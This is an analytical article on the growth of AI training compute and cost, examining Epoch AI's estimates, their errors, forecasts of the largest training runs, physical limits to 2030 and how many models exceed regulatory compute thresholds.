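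Sevilla and colleagues considered the effect of sampling before Epoch adopted the cost criterion, and expected the opposite bias. They argued that adding less-cited papers evenly across years would lower the whole line without changing its slope. In recent years, though, the largest models had grown more slowly than the rest, so a sample with too many large, recent models would make the doubling time too long. Their argument concerns how fast each group grows, but the cost criterion changes the share of large models over time. If that share rises, the line can steepen even when the large models grow slowly.

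The fitted growth rate for notable models rose from 4.1× in May 2024, before Epoch AI added cost to its criteria, to 4.7× in the later fit. The later sample also includes new releases and revised entries, so the cost criterion may explain little of the difference.

A fit to the top 5 deliberately includes only the models with the most compute, because it measures how fast compute is growing at the top of the field. Missing models can still bias it, since undisclosed training runs larger than Grok 4's would make recent growth look too slow.

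### Errors in the estimates

An error in a compute estimate affects the growth rate more over a short period. If the estimate at one end of a comparison is wrong by a factor of *e*, the annual growth factor over *T* years is wrong by a factor of *e*^(1/*T*). For example, estimated growth of 5× per year amounts to 3,125× over five years. If the final estimate is three times too high, the true growth is 1,042×, or 4.0× per year. If it is three times too low, the true growth is 9,375×, or 6.2× per year. Epoch's "Confident" label allows an error of about this size. Over 15 years, the same error would change the annual rate only to 4.6× or 5.4×.

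A regression on many models is more stable than a comparison of two, because independent errors tend to cancel out. An error that affects every model equally does not change the slope, but errors that change over time do, and these have at least two likely sources. When developers gave no utilization for their chips, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%, far below the 30–50% now typical of large runs. If early models reached 30%, the estimates for them are three times too low. Estimates for recent models from secretive developers often rely on benchmark scores, which tend to give figures that are too high. Both errors make growth look faster than it was. Resampling does not reveal them, since it treats each model's error as independent.

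### Parameters and cost

Parameter counts have grown more slowly than compute. In the 2021 collection of parameter counts, as Sevilla and colleagues summarise it, counts doubled every 18 to 24 months across all domains from 2000 to 2021, or grew 1.4–1.6× per year. For language models, the doubling time fell to between 4 and 8 months after a break in the trend between 2016 and 2018.

That faster growth did not last. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, because it was trained on more data with about the same compute. Lohn observed in 2023 that the best models often had fewer parameters than those of earlier years. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so its growth factor is roughly the product of theirs. Our World in Data reports that datasets for large language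 models have tripled in size each year. With compute growing 5× per year, this implies that the number of parameters used per token has grown about 1.7× per year.

For training cost, Epoch has published two quite different growth rates. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found growth of 2.4× per year, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. They used 41 models that were in the top 10 by compute when released between October 2015 and December 2023. Their measure is the value that the hardware loses during the training run, plus the cost of energy:

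hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

The calculation uses 8,760, the number of hours in a year, and 0.32, the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as better ones appear. It puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $40 million including energy, although buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. Using cloud rental prices instead changes the growth rate only slightly, to 2.5×. Excluding models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, raises it to 3.0×. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what TPUs cost to make because Google does not sell them.

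The dashboard of November 2026 gives 3.5× per year but no period or method. The title of Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, implies a third rate, 2.8×, although the accompanying text still says 2.4×. Epoch AI lists the costs behind that article, rounded mostly to one significant figure, for 59 models up to Grok 4. Straight-line fits to different parts of the list give:

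| Models in the list | Number | Cost growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to December 2023 | 51 | 2.4× |
| September 2016 to July 2025 | 59 | 2.75× |
| 2018 to July 2025 | 52 | 3.5× |
| 2020 to July 2025 | 38 | 4.6× |

The period alone can therefore explain the difference. The 2.4× covers the years up to 2023, and adding models from 2024 and 2025 gives a doubling time of about eight months, as in the title. Starting in 2018 gives the dashboard's 3.5×, though Epoch may have reached that figure another way, such as by excluding TPUs. Total spending on compute, which includes running models for users, has grown at similar rates of 4× per year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

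The higher estimate of spending growth, 3.5× per year, also fits the current compute trend better than the lower one, 2.4×. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 1.49× per year since 2023. Compute should therefore grow by about 5.2× per year (3.5 × 1.49) at the higher rate, but by only 3.6× at the lower rate unless developers also use their chips more efficiently or switch to faster number formats.

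## Forecasts built on the growth rates, and how they have fared

The simplest forecast takes the largest model of some past date and multiplies its compute by the same factor every year:

future compute = starting compute × growth factor^years

In 2024 Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, which came out in late May 2020 and took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, to GPT-4, which came out 2.8 years later. Growth of 4× per year gives about 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and growth of 5× gives about 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two, at 2 × 10^25. The table extends the calculation to 2025 and adds OpenAI's 2018 trend, a doubling every 3.4 months.

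| Model | Release | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | At 4× per year | At 5× per year | At 11.5× per year (OpenAI's trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^28 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^28 |

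The close match for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra is weak evidence because Epoch fitted the growth rates to data that already included both models. A forecaster with data up to June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2× per year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Extrapolating at 3× to 7× per year gives a range of 6 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The Grok models are a fairer test because xAI released them after Epoch had published its rates. Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is growth of 4.3× per year.

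OpenAI's trend predicts about 160 times as much training compute as Grok 4 used. A training run of that size would have cost over $100 billion at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated the trend in 2022. Epoch AI cites them for the point that compute cannot keep growing much faster than Moore's law for many years, because spending would have to grow much faster than the economy.

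### The largest run since Grok 4

If training compute grew 4× per year from GPT-3, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. At 5× per year, it would reach 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4 is still the largest model known to Epoch AI, and if nobody has trained a larger one, growth since GPT-3 has averaged only 3.1× per year.

Outsiders have guessed at the compute used for larger runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall compute supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, notes that this is roughly what Epoch's trend would predict. The 4× line passes 10^27 in April 2026. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, estimated in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

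According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes post-training. Nesov replied in the same thread that Mythos and its sibling Fable could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", but now worked with 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. If that is right, Grok 4 may still have used the most training compute of any model that outsiders can assess.

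### The 2022 projection of a slowdown

Epoch tried to allow for an eventual slowdown as early as 2022. In Epoch AI's projection, compute at first doubles every six months, and growth then slides back towards Moore's law, with a doubling time of about 20 months. The timing depends on how fast computing gets cheaper:

| Scenario | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialized chips | Fast growth lasts until about | Weight |
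|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Almost none | 2030 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 2034 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 2040 | 5% |

The growth rate in each simulated future is a weighted average of the fast and slow rates. If *r* is the date at which growth is supposed to be halfway back to Moore's law, the weight on the fast rate in year *t* is

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(r − 2022)²))

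Epoch describes this weight as one half at date *r*, but the published formula gives 0.61. The weight falls to one half after 9.4 years instead of 8 in the bearish scenario, or 18% later, so the formula keeps growth fast for somewhat longer than Epoch describes.

For 2025, the projection put the largest training run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. By Epoch's estimate, Grok 4 used six times the central figure, and it would still be above the range if that estimate were three times too high. The simulations varied the growth rates and the date of the slowdown, but did not account for one developer getting far ahead of the trend, as xAI did. The range for 2030 is 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29, and Grok 4 roughly reached its lower end five years early.

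Epoch called these figures "projections, not predictions". It wanted to see when training runs would reach the amounts of compute that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had proposed as sufficient for transformative AI. It projected that they would reach Cotra's median amount, about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, in August 2046, without accounting for better algorithms. It is still unknown whether growth will slow when projected, since even the bearish scenario has the faster growth lasting until about 2030.

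### The 2024 report on limits to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examines physical limits one by one and estimates how large a training run each would permit by 2030. It assumes that runs last two to nine months and that a developer could obtain 10–40% of the available power or chips.

| Limit | Assumed supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
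| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Today's chip networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency matters because each training step must finish before the next one starts. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data helps less and less.

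Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

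Epoch expected total US data center capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 going to other uses and 30 left for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run needed.

Training compute has to grow by only 3.0× per year from Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest known data center, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A nine-month training run using the whole site at 40% utilization, in 16-bit arithmetic, would total 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 28 times Grok 4's compute but only a fourteenth of the 2030 figure. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months. At that pace, a single site could handle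 the 2030 run by early 2029. However, Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, when that pace would require about 6 million.

Epoch asked what was technically possible and left open whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. It also did not consider that they might hold back on purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each laboratory would agree not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In comments, Nesov also mentions an Anthropic pretraining run that the company has delayed to January 2027. If such commitments spread, growth could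 slow well before power or chips run out.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI measured how fast the number of chips, the length of runs and the speed of chips have grown among frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The growth factors multiply, so each one's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Their product is 3.6×, below the 4.2× that Epoch measured directly, because different models are missing different figures. Utilization also seems to have risen, by about 1.1× per year, but Epoch had data for only 22 models and left it out. When the analysis covers the top 5 models instead of the top 10, the increase in the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

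Run length cannot keep growing like this. A developer that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and algorithms of the starting date, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. For a fixed finishing date, there is a length beyond which starting earlier makes the model worse. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* per year and chips by a factor of *h*, the best length in months is

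12 / (ln a + ln h)

With Epoch AI's figures of 3× per year for algorithms and 1.35× for chips per dollar, this gives a best training run length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months given uncertainty in the inputs. Faster progress shortens the best length, which would be under six months if algorithms improved by 6× per year. Frontier language model runs have lengthened by 1.4× per year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4.5's run, at an estimated 90 to 165 days, was still well short of it.

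Without longer runs, 5× annual growth would drop to 3.6× (5 / 1.4) unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5× per year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. The largest training run therefore needs a growing share of that computing power. The share must grow by about 1.4× per year while runs keep getting longer, and double every year to sustain 5× growth once their length levels off.

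A 90-day run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 160,000 H100s at 40% utilization, or 0.8% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that *Largest AI Data Center* counts as sold through 2025. If that share doubles every year from there, it reaches 10% in the second half of 2029 and 40% two years later. Epoch's 2024 report gave those two shares as the bounds of what one developer could gather, so on these assumptions the chip supply would begin to slow the 5× trend around the end of the decade.

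### GPT-5 and the prediction for GPT-6

Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI finding a cheaper way to improve its models. Before September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training as had previously taken $200 million.

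OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow, suitable training data was scarce, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI, interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. Josh You thought that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years was unrealistic, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Every three years might be feasible, and would require growth of a little under 5× per year.

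Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, after which any further increase would be expensive. Developers would then have reason to scale up pre-training again, and they would have the hardware to do it. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027, or about nine times Grok 4's compute. Epoch warned that a shortage of good data or of reinforcement learning tasks could limit compute growth.

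The prediction is still unresolved. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Pachocki has published a curve of pretraining loss that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The curve does not show how much compute the models took. Loss also depends on a developer's data, model design and algorithms, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out. A lower loss for GPT-6 could therefore come from a larger run, a more efficient one, or both. GPT-6 could also have used more compute than GPT-4.5 without exceeding Grok 4's. You's forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027 is just as hard to check.

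### The largest model and the best model

The 5× trend describes the largest models, which are often not the most capable. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of less than 1.6× per year, whereas growth of 5× per year would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period. Epoch cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a large model that did not clearly beat its rivals, and says it used more than three times GPT-4's compute. But Epoch's own list gives a preliminary figure of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth, only 2.5 times the figure for GPT-4.

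Grok 4 is a clearer case. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Lohn thought xAI had tried to make up for weaker methods by spending more, since spending money is easier than improving algorithms.

By late 2026 other developers held the records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led with 166 when it came out, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up research on them, so capabilities could advance faster even if training runs stop growing.

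### How many models pass 10^26 FLOP

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, so regulators also want to know how many models will exceed that threshold. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected the compute of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the top. In the middle scenario, the largest run grows by 4.6× per year.

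| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Far fewer than 30 models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, from about mid-2025, gives only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, an estimate above 10^26. The Opus 4 figure is largely guesswork, and McCandlish's remark about overestimates makes it look doubtful. Grok 4 brings the total to three. GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if the evidence about its hardware is more reliable than its benchmark-based estimate.

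The list is well over a year old, and undisclosed runs would add to the count. Even so, the forecast of 30 now looks too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold, and Epoch counts a model and its post-trained successors once, so a year of frequent releases may add only a few entries. The forecast assumed that developers near the frontier would keep enlarging their training runs, but at least one leading developer got ahead largely by other means.

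Epoch had concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. Anthropic, by contrast, has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the higher threshold can miss capable models, and that the lower one might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently.
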